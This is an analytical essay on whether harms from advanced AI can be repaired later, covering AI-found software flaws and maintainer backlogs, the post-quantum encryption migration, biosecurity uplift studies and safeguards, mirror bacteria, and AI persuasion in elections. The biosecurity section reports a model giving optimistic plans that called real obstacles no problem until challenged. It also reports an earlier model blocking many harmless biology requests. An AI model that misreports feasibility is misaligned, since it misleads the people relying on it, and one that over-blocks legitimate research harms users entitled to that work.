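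In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an optional service that sends findings to open-source projects and leaves much of the checking to them. Of 34 published reports about curl, the project decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Patrick Garrity. That is a success rate of about a quarter among the assessed reports, compared with 90.6 percent in Anthropic's May figures.

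Both rates can be accurate. Experts have searched curl for years, so it probably has few serious flaws left. Suppose a tool finds every real flaw but also raises ten false alarms in every program of a certain size. In a program with 90 real flaws, 90 percent of its reports are correct, but in one with three, only 23 percent are. As programs get safer, maintainers will have to read more false reports for each real flaw unless the tools get better at filtering out false alarms.

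### The dispute over the count

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings. When VulnCheck examined it in November, it listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September the total had grown by 11,813 and the number of fixes by 15. Garrity wrote that this "looks like a staggering failure".

Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, so the overall repair rate of 0.6 percent (217 of 37,966) understates how well they respond. In the September figures, Garrity counted 202 fixed findings and 2,096 more that Anthropic had reported without confirming a fix, so maintainers had fixed about 9 percent of the flaws they knew about.

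Even that may be too low. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings at the time, more than twice the number in its ledger, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. If the dashboard is right and covers the same reports, maintainers had fixed about 18 percent of them. The ledger seems incomplete. Anthropic had updated it only in occasional batches, and by November VulnCheck had separately traced 442 CVEs, the standard public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work.

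In May, Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low patch count: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the model was adding work to an overloaded system. The later counts make the first explanation less persuasive. Anthropic had sent out at least 1,129 reports by May 22, and their 90 days ended in August. Even if all 421 patches were for those reports, almost two-thirds would have had no patch by September. Some reports were surely mistaken and needed no patch, but the remaining delay looks more like the result of a shortage of people than a matter of timing.

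Claude also rated the findings as more serious than maintainers did. Of the findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for maintainers. Maintainers may be inclined to play down their own mistakes, but they have better information than the model about how people use their programs and whether an attacker could reach the faulty part.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it tracked. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that the project worked, because attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already found and patched. Or the low number may be normal, since attackers ignore most published vulnerabilities. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the same flaws attackers would have found without the project.

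Some evidence suggests that other people are finding the flaws in Anthropic's queue. Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Garrity had predicted this, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. Batch updates may account for part of the jump, but in 18 cases maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic told them about it. If honest researchers are finding these flaws, attackers with similar tools probably can too.

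### How fast attackers move

Attackers were getting faster before AI could do much of the work for them. Google's security company Mandiant measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. It has since fallen below zero, so on average attackers now exploit a flaw before its patch is released.

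AI therefore accounts for only part of the present danger. Skilled attackers were already exploiting flaws so quickly that defenders had lost most of the time they once had to install patches. AI may let many more people attack many more targets at that speed. In *Cyber chief*, a statement from November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place.

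The negative average also strengthens the case for searching for flaws early, because installing patches faster does nothing against an attack that comes before the patch. Defenders can prevent such an attack only by finding the flaw first or by using defenses that work whether or not anyone knows about the flaw. Anthropic recommends defenses of this kind, including safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed records that help staff notice an intruder. AI can also help detect intruders. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

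### Whether defenders are gaining

Every flaw on Anthropic's list existed before the model found it, so the growing backlog does not prove that AI has made software less safe. The list becomes dangerous when attackers can find the same flaws or steal the list.

Glasswing's head start lasted about five or six months, until open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview. Mozilla and many of the corporate partners used that time well, and each flaw they fixed will stay fixed unless a later change reintroduces it. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had found were still unfixed when the head start ended, and attackers can now use comparable models to look for them.

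Defenders of well-funded software can therefore gain ground while the backlog grows elsewhere. But the two kinds of software are hard to separate, because companies build their products from open-source components. A bank may fix every flaw in its own code within a week and still depend on a library that one volunteer maintains in their spare time.

Anthropic expects clearing the backlog to be a large but temporary effort, because the backlog consists of old mistakes and developers will use AI to catch new ones before release. It has begun working with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort and process reports. The effort will be temporary only if new code contains fewer flaws per year in total, which is uncertain because AI also lets people write much more code. More immediately, premise 2 depends on whether someone pays for maintenance. AI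 companies would speed up the slowest step if they sent finished, tested patches with their reports and paid people to review them, but not if they only sent another 12,000 findings.

### Encryption: the remedy came first

Encryption does two jobs on the internet. *Key agreement* lets two computers settle on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to, and they then use the key to scramble their messages. A *digital signature* proves that a website or a software update comes from its supposed source. Both jobs rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to solve. For example, it is easy to multiply two enormous prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the product.

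A large quantum computer could solve the math problems behind the most common methods for key agreement and digital signatures. The US standards agency, NIST, therefore published replacements in 2024, called post-quantum standards because they should withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM handles key agreement and ML-DSA handles signatures. No quantum computer is yet large enough to break the old methods.

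AI gave people another reason to switch. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency, also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to the new standards, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

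On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and declined to publish their methods. They also moved up the migration of their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Nobody has said publicly which methods are affected. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several unapproved methods but does not say that anyone has broken them. It suggests a larger version of RSA, the best-known of the old methods, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch, so it presumably doesn't expect all of RSA to fail soon. Keenan Skelly, a security executive quoted in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), notes that the recommended algorithms are the same and only the timetable has changed.

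This is close to an ideal case for the fix-it-later argument. Premise 1 already holds and no future AI has to invent anything, so the outcome depends entirely on deployment.

### How far the migration has come

The move to post-quantum key agreement is well advanced. Cloudflare already uses it for 73 percent of human connections to its network, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Whitehouse put the protected share of British internet traffic at about 70 percent. Most users did nothing, because browsers and large online services updated themselves.

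Signatures are far behind. Even Cloudflare's protected connections still rely on the old methods to prove a website's identity. Shachar Hirshberg, chief executive of the security company Artemis, told gHale that 95 percent of the certificates Artemis sees among its customers use a common version of RSA, and none are post-quantum. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue post-quantum certificates by the end of March 2027. It has moved its deadline for the whole migration from 2029 to 2027 (Cloudflare, 2026).

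Governments have given themselves more time. An executive order of June 2026 sped up the US federal migration, and *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) turned the order into instructions for agencies. According to Matishak and Martin, the most important systems must switch their key agreement by 2030 and their signatures by 2031, and everything else must follow by 2035. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to finish by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed that this date is not optional.

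Some of the delay comes from the first task on the NSA's list, which is to find out where an organization uses encryption. Many organizations don't know. It may be in a payment terminal, an old backup system or a program from a supplier that no longer exists. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that manages digital certificates, told Otto that critical infrastructure and other organizations with little money or staff would find the work hardest.

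### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether a migration will finish in time. An organization is in trouble if

secrecy needed + migration time > time to the break

The first term is how long its data must stay secret, the second is how long it will take to switch to safe encryption, and the third is how long until someone can break the old encryption.

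Suppose a hospital needs to keep its records secret for ten years, will take five years to migrate, and has three years until the break. The sum on the left is 15, so the last records it sends under the old system have to stay secret until year 15, 12 years after the break. The table shows what happens to records sent at different times if an attacker is recording the traffic.

| When the hospital sends the records | They must stay secret until | The attacker can read them from | Years of exposure |
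|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 10 | Year 3 | 7 |
| Year 3 | Year 13 | Year 3 | 10 |
| Year 5, just before the switch | Year 15 | Year 5 | 10 |

Throughout those 12 years, the attacker can read some records that should still be secret. No single record is exposed for the whole period, because the attacker can't read the last ones until the hospital sends them.

Migrating faster has limited benefit because it doesn't protect records already sent. If the hospital switched everything this afternoon, the records it sent this morning would still be exposed for seven years. To avoid any exposure, it would have had to finish migrating seven years ago.

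### Why nobody can repair recorded traffic

A late software patch still protects people from the next attack, but a late change of encryption protects only new messages. An attacker who recorded the old messages still has copies, which the sender can't re-encrypt. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

People can sometimes make a stolen secret useless by replacing it, as when a company changes its passwords or a bank issues new cards. But a patient can't change a medical history, and a government can't take back an informant's name once a foreign intelligence service has it. The harm to the informant may well be irrecoverable, though none of these harms is on the scale of human extinction.

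The previous section counted the gap as zero if the remedy was in place before attackers could use the hazard. That isn't early enough for encrypted data, because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it after the break. If secrets must last ten years, the remedy has to be in place ten years before the break. So although the standards were published in 2024 and there has been no public break yet, the defenders' lead is much smaller than it seems.

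AI also makes the third term in Mosca's inequality, the time until the encryption is broken, harder to estimate. With quantum computers, people could follow the machines' progress and guess how many years remained. A mathematical discovery can come without warning, and whoever makes it can keep it secret. Neither Whitehouse nor the companies have said whether exploiting the new weaknesses would require a quantum computer. If not, the time remaining may depend mainly on when someone else makes the same discovery.

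Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by months rather than years. If the same were true of the mathematical ability needed here, others might find the weaknesses in 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migrations and years before the government deadlines. This is a rough guess, because the discoveries came from unreleased models whose lead is unknown. But Anthropic and OpenAI warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

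### Signatures and old hardware

Recorded traffic is not a problem for signatures. Someone who learns to forge a website's signature in 2030 can impersonate the site from then on, but can't go back and impersonate it in 2026. A website therefore only needs to finish migrating its signatures before the old ones can be forged, however long its secrets need to last, which is a good reason for companies to have upgraded key agreement first.

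The exception is equipment with the old method built in. Many devices use a permanent key to check whether an update to their basic software, or firmware, is genuine. An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature could install their own software. According to gHale's summary of the NSA's advice, such keys may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Skelly's examples include laptops, routers, firewalls and office badge readers.

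If a company buys a router today that lasts ten years, and quantum computers can break its encryption after three, the router is vulnerable for the last seven. The company can fix this by replacing the router, whereas it can't undo the loss of secrets, but few organizations have set aside money for replacements. From January 1, 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, which at least stops the problem from growing there.

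### Whether the replacement will last

The new standards may also have weaknesses. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic separately reported that its model had found a new way to attack some lattice problems with a quantum computer. Lattices are regular grids of points, and their mathematics underlies both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by outside cryptographers, explains that against the actual standards the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which already need far more than anyone has.

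The result matters because, under the new attack, larger keys add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had expected. The group expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards in practice. It still recommends migrating from the old methods because a far smaller quantum computer could break them.

In the same research, however, Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any of the main lattice systems. It found no better attack of any kind on systems that use unstructured lattices, which lack the regularities that the new attack exploits, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind these systems. They are less efficient, but they give defenders an alternative. Cryptographers trust a method largely because capable people have tried to break it and failed, so a strong AI's failure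 to break it is also useful evidence.

CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had a 5 percent chance of failing over the next 20 years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 percent. The failures may not be independent, since an AI good enough at mathematics to break one method might soon break the other. The group therefore wants systems that let people replace any single method quickly. An organization that spends five years moving to ML-KEM will close the current gap, but if it builds ML-KEM in so deeply that replacing it would take another five years, the next gap will be just as long.

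## Biodefense: when the damage may be irreversible

A company can restore a wiped computer from a backup, but nobody can bring back people who die in a pandemic. Biology is therefore the main test of premise 4, that society can survive and repair the damage done in the gap.

A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease. A contagious one spreads without further effort from the person who released it. Some malicious software does this too, but a company can unplug an infected server, while people can't isolate themselves as completely because they still have to eat, work and care for one another. Vaccinating a billion people also takes longer than distributing a software update, because factories have to make the doses, nurses have to give the injections, and people have to agree to have them.

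The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without COVID-19. Societies survived that, but a pathogen that spread as easily and killed most of the people it infected might leave too few workers to run the farms, power stations and hospitals that survivors need. No society would knowingly accept even one such event, so defenders have to prevent all of them.

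Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to cause a catastrophe like that, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 1 percent a year. If AI raises the number of capable people to 100,000, and they are no more malicious than the first 1,000, that chance rises to about 63 percent. The numbers are invented, but this effect is why researchers care so much about whether AI can give novices the skills of experts.

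### How much AI helps novices

Researchers call the extra ability a person gets from AI *uplift*, and usually measure it against what people can do with the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that uplift is real but mostly affects work on a computer. Early tests found little uplift even in that work. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a slight benefit, which could have been due to chance. The research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI.

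The largest public laboratory trial also found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal experience eight weeks in a laboratory to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters turned off.

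Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). However, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people in the AI group reached the step. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with AI rated the AI as less helpful at the end than they had near the beginning.

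Results on paper are much more striking. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chan and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of the AI-written plans worked.

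Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of success as making success almost five times more likely, but the increase in probability is smaller. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54 percent of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That would be more worrying than the result of the eight-week trial, but AISI has not published enough detail to compare the two.

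The disagreement is largely about *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on it as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire such skills alone, but not how often people fail. The trial suggests that most do.

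### What the newest models can do

Hong and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old, so the companies' own tests are the main evidence about current models. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.

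In its September 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it could not be sure whether the model crossed the lower threshold, but treated it as though it did. The model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions, where experts average 0.22. Biology specialists who tried to misuse it gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time. None of the specialists has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading expert.

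The model's weaknesses matter most for novices. It produced optimistic plans and described real obstacles as no problem until someone challenged it, so users carried its errors forward unless they knew enough to object. This may partly explain why high test scores have translated so poorly into laboratory success. It also suggests that trials with novices could miss the people AI helps most, who already have some training and can tell good advice from bad.

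In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November report on the next version. In a 16-hour exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an exercise with the weaker Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees the model stays below the higher threshold, but he doubts these tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, urges Anthropic to run larger tests with people and let others assess the risk independently.

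OpenAI similarly treats its models as "High" in biological capability, below the top level of "Critical", in its *GPT-5.6 August update*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* gives a specialized life-sciences model the same rating. Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which AI has designed a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

Some companies measure only how much danger a release would add. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus. Some used Reflection's model and others used another company's model, Kimi K3. The trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. Comparing a new model with an existing one is reasonable for a single release, but a series of releases, each slightly more helpful than the last, could add a great deal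 of danger even if none of them looked alarming.

### Keeping dangerous help away from attackers

AI companies try to delay the start of the gap by restricting what their models will do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets a version with strong biology safeguards, and vetted biomedical researchers can apply for one with fewer.

These safeguards also hinder research that might produce remedies. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut by about 85 percent the number of biology requests that an earlier model blocked, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Good and bad uses can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic parts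 of snake venom. Anthropic also addresses the fix-it-later problem there, saying that developers must take care that new biological risks don't arrive before the benefits.

Safeguards can also lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026. Some people do try to misuse the models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, though those cases involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos.

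Specialized biological tools are harder to control than chatbots. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools, which found that 61.5 percent of those it rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. The developers of one model left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers partly restored the missing ability by training the model further.

### A repair before publication

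Someone with a design on a computer still needs physical DNA, and companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past the screening software. They worked with four DNA companies to test and repair the software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page by co-author Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. An updated version was already in use by the time the study appeared in *Science*.

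The researchers quietly fixed the weakness before they published it, as happens with a well-handled software flaw. They could distribute the fix quickly because relatively few companies do the screening.

Wittmann and colleagues report that the repair "greatly" improved detection, but it did not catch everything. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks predicting harmful proteins that nobody has designed yet will be a significant challenge. Chan and colleagues add that laboratories can increasingly make their own DNA on desktop machines, so screening by suppliers may cover a shrinking share of the DNA produced.

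### What speeds up and what doesn't

If a pathogen gets out, people have to detect it, avoid catching it, vaccinate against it and treat those who fall ill. AI can help with the research behind these steps, but people still have to carry them out. Anthropic gave five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of crop-disease specialists from those of general biologists, and seven of the nine participants who were asked said the task would have been impossible without the model.

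Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage or hospital swabs, and AI can help find unfamiliar sequences in the enormous amount of data this produces, but someone still has to collect the samples, pay for the sequencing and act on the warning. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which monitors the world's readiness for outbreaks, found persistent weaknesses in early detection during 2025. Its *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) lists outbreaks that include measles, mpox and Ebola, all diseases doctors already knew how to recognize.

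Protective equipment can help before anyone has identified the pathogen. AI might suggest better materials for masks, but hospitals ran short of them in early 2020 because stocks were low and factories could not expand fast enough. Respirators with replaceable filters last for years, so governments can buy them in advance.

Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus in the air. AI can help engineers model how air moves through a building and decide where to put the equipment. Electricians then have to install it in schools, offices and hospitals, and researchers need at least a season of illness to measure how much it helps.

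AI is already useful in the early stages of vaccine development. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used models trained on protein sequences to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The later stages depend on trials and factories.

Treatments are the weakest part of biodefense. According to IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026), their funding is falling and most candidates are stuck in Phase 1, the first small trials in people. AI can propose many more drugs, but if nobody pays for the later trials, it will only add to the number of candidates stuck in Phase 1.

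### Two days out of 342

Researchers published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020. The American company Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| Design | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses, until a volunteer received one | 63 |
| Early trials, until the final trial began | 133 |
| Final trial and US authorization | 144 |
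| Total | 342 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. If it had also eliminated the 63 days of preparation, 277 days would have remained. Even those 277 days were unusually fast, because governments paid companies to build up production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine slightly sooner, after 326 days in total.

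Getting the vaccine to people took longer than developing it. At the end of 2021, 378 days after Moderna's authorization, only about half the world's population had completed a first course of any COVID-19 vaccine. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a dose.

CEPI's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* describes an international plan to make it possible to deliver tests, vaccines and treatments within 100 days of the declaration of a global health emergency. The declaration for COVID-19 came on January 30, 2020, so the deadline would have been May 9. Moderna's vaccine came 223 days after that.

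No improvement in vaccine design can save that much time. Researchers would have to do much of the testing before an outbreak, for example by trying prototype vaccines against each family of viruses. Regulators and hospitals would have to agree in advance on how to run the remaining trials. AI may make prototypes cheaper and help choose the best ones, but most of this preparation takes money and organization.

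While AI has been getting much better at designing remedies, governments have been cutting funding for the programs that turn those designs into medicine. IPPS's *Fifth Implementation Report* describes how budget cuts and the closure of major US programs disrupted work on tests, treatments and vaccines. The 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas", according to ANRS's *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission*, an announcement by the French infectious disease research agency.

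Even 100 days is a long time for an outbreak that grows exponentially. If infections double every week, 1,000 become about 20 million in that time, but only about 12,000 if people can lengthen the doubling time to four weeks. Slowing the spread in those first months may therefore save more lives than finishing the vaccine another few weeks sooner.

### Protection against an unknown threat

Good masks and clean air protect against many airborne diseases, including new ones. If people install these defenses in advance, there is in principle no gap between the hazard and the remedy. Nobody needs to predict the pathogen or wait for more capable AI, so this approach avoids the slowest steps in the chain.

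Whether masks and clean air can stop an outbreak depends on how contagious the disease is and how much of its spread they reach. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. If masks prevent half of these infections and clean air prevents half of the rest, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. But if half of all infections happen in homes and other unprotected places, the average is about 1.9 and the outbreak keeps growing. To stop it, the defenses would have to cover the places where about 89 percent of infections occur. For a disease twice as contagious, even complete coverage would leave the average at 1.5.

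These defenses also do little against diseases spread by insects or food. The defenses have to last, but filters clog, stockpiles expire, and people may stop wearing masks long before a vaccine arrives.

General defenses could therefore plausibly make the gap survivable, in the sense that enough people would live through an outbreak to rebuild, but the claim that they would stop every pathogen is too strong. A government could store a reusable respirator for every person who runs the water supply, the power grid or the food system, and protect the buildings where they work. Many people might still die, but the survivors would have electricity and food while researchers finished a vaccine. For airborne diseases, these measures could make an otherwise irrecoverable catastrophe recoverable, and they require no scientific breakthrough.

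### Mirror life

All these defenses may fail against some biological hazards. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. In mirror bacteria, all the handed molecules would be reversed. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, but scientists have made individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly.

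The same property could make a whole mirror organism extremely dangerous. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a statement from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research center, warns that such bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and escape the predators that normally keep bacteria in check. They could then spread through the environment as well as from person to person, and masks would not protect forests or crops.

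In December 2024 a group of scientists called for a halt to the creation of mirror bacteria "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reports that the scientists had at first doubted the danger. One of them, Kate Adamala, had worked toward making mirror cells, but she says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she now fears irreversible ecological damage. Other members of the group describe themselves in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who consider mirror bacteria an exception.

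Their advice directly challenges premise 1. More capable AI might well find a drug that cures a patient infected with mirror bacteria, but there may be no practical way to remove the bacteria from soil and oceans or to treat every wild animal and plant. Nobody could fully test a solution without first making the organism. Mirror bacteria may therefore be the kind of technology Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes, one with no feasible defense.

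Society would give up unusually little by not creating mirror bacteria. The Venter Institute sees no benefit that would outweigh the risks, and says chemists can already make the mirror molecules that medicine needs. So far, scientists seem to be following the advice. The researchers writing for Think Global Health know of no one still trying to create mirror bacteria. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), an article in a British biology magazine, reports on the efforts since the warning to prevent their creation.

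Keeping laboratories from making mirror bacteria may become harder. The Venter Institute thinks making them would take at least a decade of expensive work, and *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay on the warning, puts them decades away at the current pace. But the essay's estimate explicitly excludes any large acceleration from AI. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that further progress could allow more people to attempt it. An agreement not to make mirror bacteria may be enough while only a few specialist laboratories could make them. If AI lets thousands of other laboratories do so, a single one that ignores the agreement could release bacteria that no later AI can remove.

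## Information: when the damage reaches those who must adopt the remedy

A fact-check does nothing for a reader who disbelieves it, whereas a vaccine protects even someone who distrusts its makers, as long as that person takes it. Information is therefore the best test of the institutional half of premise 5, the claim that the institutions supplying the remedy still work and that people have good reason to trust them.

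Optimists argue that AI will repair the damage it does by making forgeries and false arguments easy to produce. They expect AI to check claims as quickly as people make them, cameras to attach proof of a picture's origin, and anyone to be able to ask a patient, well-informed assistant about a rumor. People may then end up better informed than they were before AI. The argument deserves to be taken seriously because early versions of all these remedies already exist and some work well.

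### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion study so far, in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A model told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points more than in a control group, and one told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

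The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, and a larger share of those claims tended to be false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Developers might therefore be able to make a model more honest without making it much less persuasive.

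In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a second team (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did, but its advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied.

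AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers had paid people to have the conversation.

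### From experiments to elections

Experiments on voters found smaller effects. In one, conducted before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

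A real campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. If 2 percent of voters did so and each moved by four points, the electorate's average would move by 0.08 points. Much of that would also fade before a distant election. When the team behind the debater study contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

This helps explain why the fears about 2024 were exaggerated. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts had expected it to be the "first AI election". Meta reported afterward that AI content on elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers miss things, but a large number of effective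 fakes would have been hard to overlook.

The 2024 evidence may already be out of date. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-made ads worth more than $137 million in the 2026 US midterm campaign, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle (People's Daily Online, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). Their effect was still unknown ten days before the vote (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026). Campaigns can also use AI to make truthful ads more cheaply, so the spending does not measure deception.

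Some operations do aim to deceive. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some outlets published them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation.

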